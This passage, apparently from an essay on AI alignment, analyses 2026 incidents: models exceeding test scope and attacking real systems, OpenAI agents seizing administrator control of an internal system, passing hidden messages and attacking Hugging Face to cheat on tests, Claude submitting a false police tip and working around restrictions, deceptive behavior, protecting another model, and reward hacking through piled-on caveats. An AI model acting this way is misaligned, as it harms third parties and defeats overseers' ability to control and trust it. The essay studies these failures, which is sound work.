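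A missing safeguard and false information were clearly part of the cause here, but Anthropic also identified two faults in the models. One was motivated reasoning, since the models may have interpreted signs of a real connection so that they could keep believing they were in a simulation. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. When Anthropic proposed this diagnosis in August, it had not yet established how far the models realized that the systems were real. Without knowing that, outsiders can't tell whether the models had a bad aim or wrongly inferred that the systems were simulated.

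An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, is harder to blame on a faulty setup, because AISI had deliberately turned on internet access for its test of Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test's scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organizations. These models all ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic puts on its general releases, as is usual in such tests, so the results are better evidence of the models' tendencies than of what an ordinary customer would encounter.

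Finding such cases can take a long time. The earliest of the four dates from January 2026, but Anthropic didn't discover it until August, after a search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed it. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The larger search comes close to providing the evidence needed to judge whether people catch flaws in time, because it included runs that nobody had complained about, though an automated search can miss things.

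OpenAI's attempt at repair went worse. According to Rogero, its models spent over two months exploiting an internal software system. They first used it to pass messages to one another and later gained administrator control. OpenAI noticed when the system crashed in early July. It removed the models' access, fixed the flaws and continued training. Within days the models had found another way to communicate through the same system, and soon afterwards they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their tests.

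Russell would expect developers to close one loophole and a capable system to find the next, as happened here. The case also supports the organizational view, since OpenAI chose to continue before it knew whether its fix was adequate. It doesn't confirm the most alarming part of Russell's argument, because the models weren't trying to avoid being switched off. But they did something uncomfortably similar when they worked around a correction to get a better score.

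Other cases look less like the pursuit of a score. Anthropic's Alignment Science blog describes models that acted against a user's instructions in order to protect another model, shape an evaluation or steer a human coworker. If no reward in training favored these actions, correcting the reward would not be enough to prevent them.

### A false tip to the police

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed some less severe behavior in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and evaded limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic calls most of this "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping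 when it can't complete a task as given.

In the best-documented case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent example tasks on random web pages and perform them. It landed on a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip claiming to recall someone who matched the description, though the page contained no description. The police website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it.

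Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions."

This is the same mistake as in the vase example. Somebody listed the harms they could think of and left one out. A person with the same list would probably have seen what its items had in common and left the police alone, which is the kind of inference inverse reward design aims at. The model instead behaved as though the list were complete. We can't tell from the published facts whether it failed to see the problem or saw it and carried on anyway.

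Anthropic thinks that clearer limits might have prevented some of these failures. But PyTorchKR's Korean summary of the report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), notes that the company also accepts that ambiguous tasks come up every day in real use. It therefore relies on training and automated monitors as well. It turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring works. The model sent the tip on July 18, but the police didn't hear about it from Anthropic until October, and the delay was what angered them.

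The workarounds are a different sort of failure, because there the model had met a limit and not just a gap in its instructions. A simple calculation shows how training could encourage this. Suppose a task earns 1 point for completion and 0 for stopping, and a model that runs into a restriction can get around it half the time. If monitors catch a tenth of the attempts and subtract a penalty $k$, trying is worth

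$$0.5 - 0.1k$$

so stopping is better only if $k$ is above 5. Developers could instead give 0.6 points for stopping and reporting the obstacle. But then a model would also do better by giving up on any legitimate task that it had less than a 60 percent chance of finishing. Anthropic has said it is changing its training to make such behavior less likely, and it will have to strike this balance somehow.

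OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra reveals less about causes. In September 2026, Reuters reported that, according to OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks. Either a flawed reward or an unintended aim could produce both problems, and the reports don't give the training details needed to tell which. They do show a safeguard working, since OpenAI held this model back, whereas in 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts.

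### How close developers come to uncertainty

Developers now describe good behavior in terms closer to some of Russell's ideas. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that a model should serve what people value, within limits that OpenAI sets, and should regard an instruction as usually the best signal of what they value, which leaves room for other evidence. Russell would have a self-driving car treat a request to go to the airport in much the same way.

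Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, takes a similar position in *An Alien Mind* (2026). He separates goal alignment, which is whether an AI tries to accomplish the goal people set for it, from value alignment, which is whether it acts reasonably even when its objectives are unclear or conflict. He adds that the boundary can blur, because caring about a goal requires trying to infer the intent behind it.

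In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to read requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and to ask about real ambiguity. It also asks Claude not to undermine human oversight, partly because flawed training could have left it with mistaken values that it can't detect. But Anthropic wants Claude to accept oversight even if it doesn't find this argument convincing, so its deference doesn't depend on being unsure of its values. Ryan Carey's example of the mistyped sign is a good reason for this choice.

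These documents describe the behavior that would often result if a model had a probability distribution over what people want and used it to calculate whether a question is worth asking. None of them gives a model such a distribution or has it do the calculation. The descriptions might be good enough if models followed them reliably, and a natural test is whether models ask questions when a request is ambiguous.

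The measurements so far aren't very encouraging. The reasoning models that Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested generally asked fewer questions when they reasoned more. But the same researchers' simulated kitchen showed that more questions aren't always better. A useful test would therefore vary how ambiguous the request is and how much harm a wrong guess would do, and check whether the model asks more when a question could change its decision. It should include restrictions as well as vague requests, because a model that asks which font the user prefers but works around a paywall without asking has learned little more than how to appear uncertain.

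Writing a better description doesn't by itself change what training rewards. According to Pachocki, one of the two main ways to train for aligned behavior is to reward actions that a judge, usually another AI, finds consistent with a written specification. He considers this very effective on average but brittle, because it depends on which situations the training covers. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's agents didn't try to manipulate people into helping them, but they crossed other boundaries that the spirit of their training should have ruled out.

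The other method uses what a model has already learned from human text, for example by strengthening the parts of it that resemble a well-behaved character. Pachocki worries that enough further training on very hard objectives can teach the model to adapt its good-sounding thoughts to whatever achieves the goal. He thinks this probably happened in the recent cybersecurity incidents with another company's model. If so, Carlsmith's hope that a machine could follow instructions safely without perfect values depends on how much its developers then train it on such objectives.

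The first method relies on an AI to judge whether an answer respected the user's intent. That judgment is another proxy, and a model can learn to score well on it without respecting that intent. Anthropic ran into this problem in February 2026, when a model trained with a reward for honesty learned to earn it by piling on disclaimers and caveats. Anthropic discarded three days of training to remove the habit.
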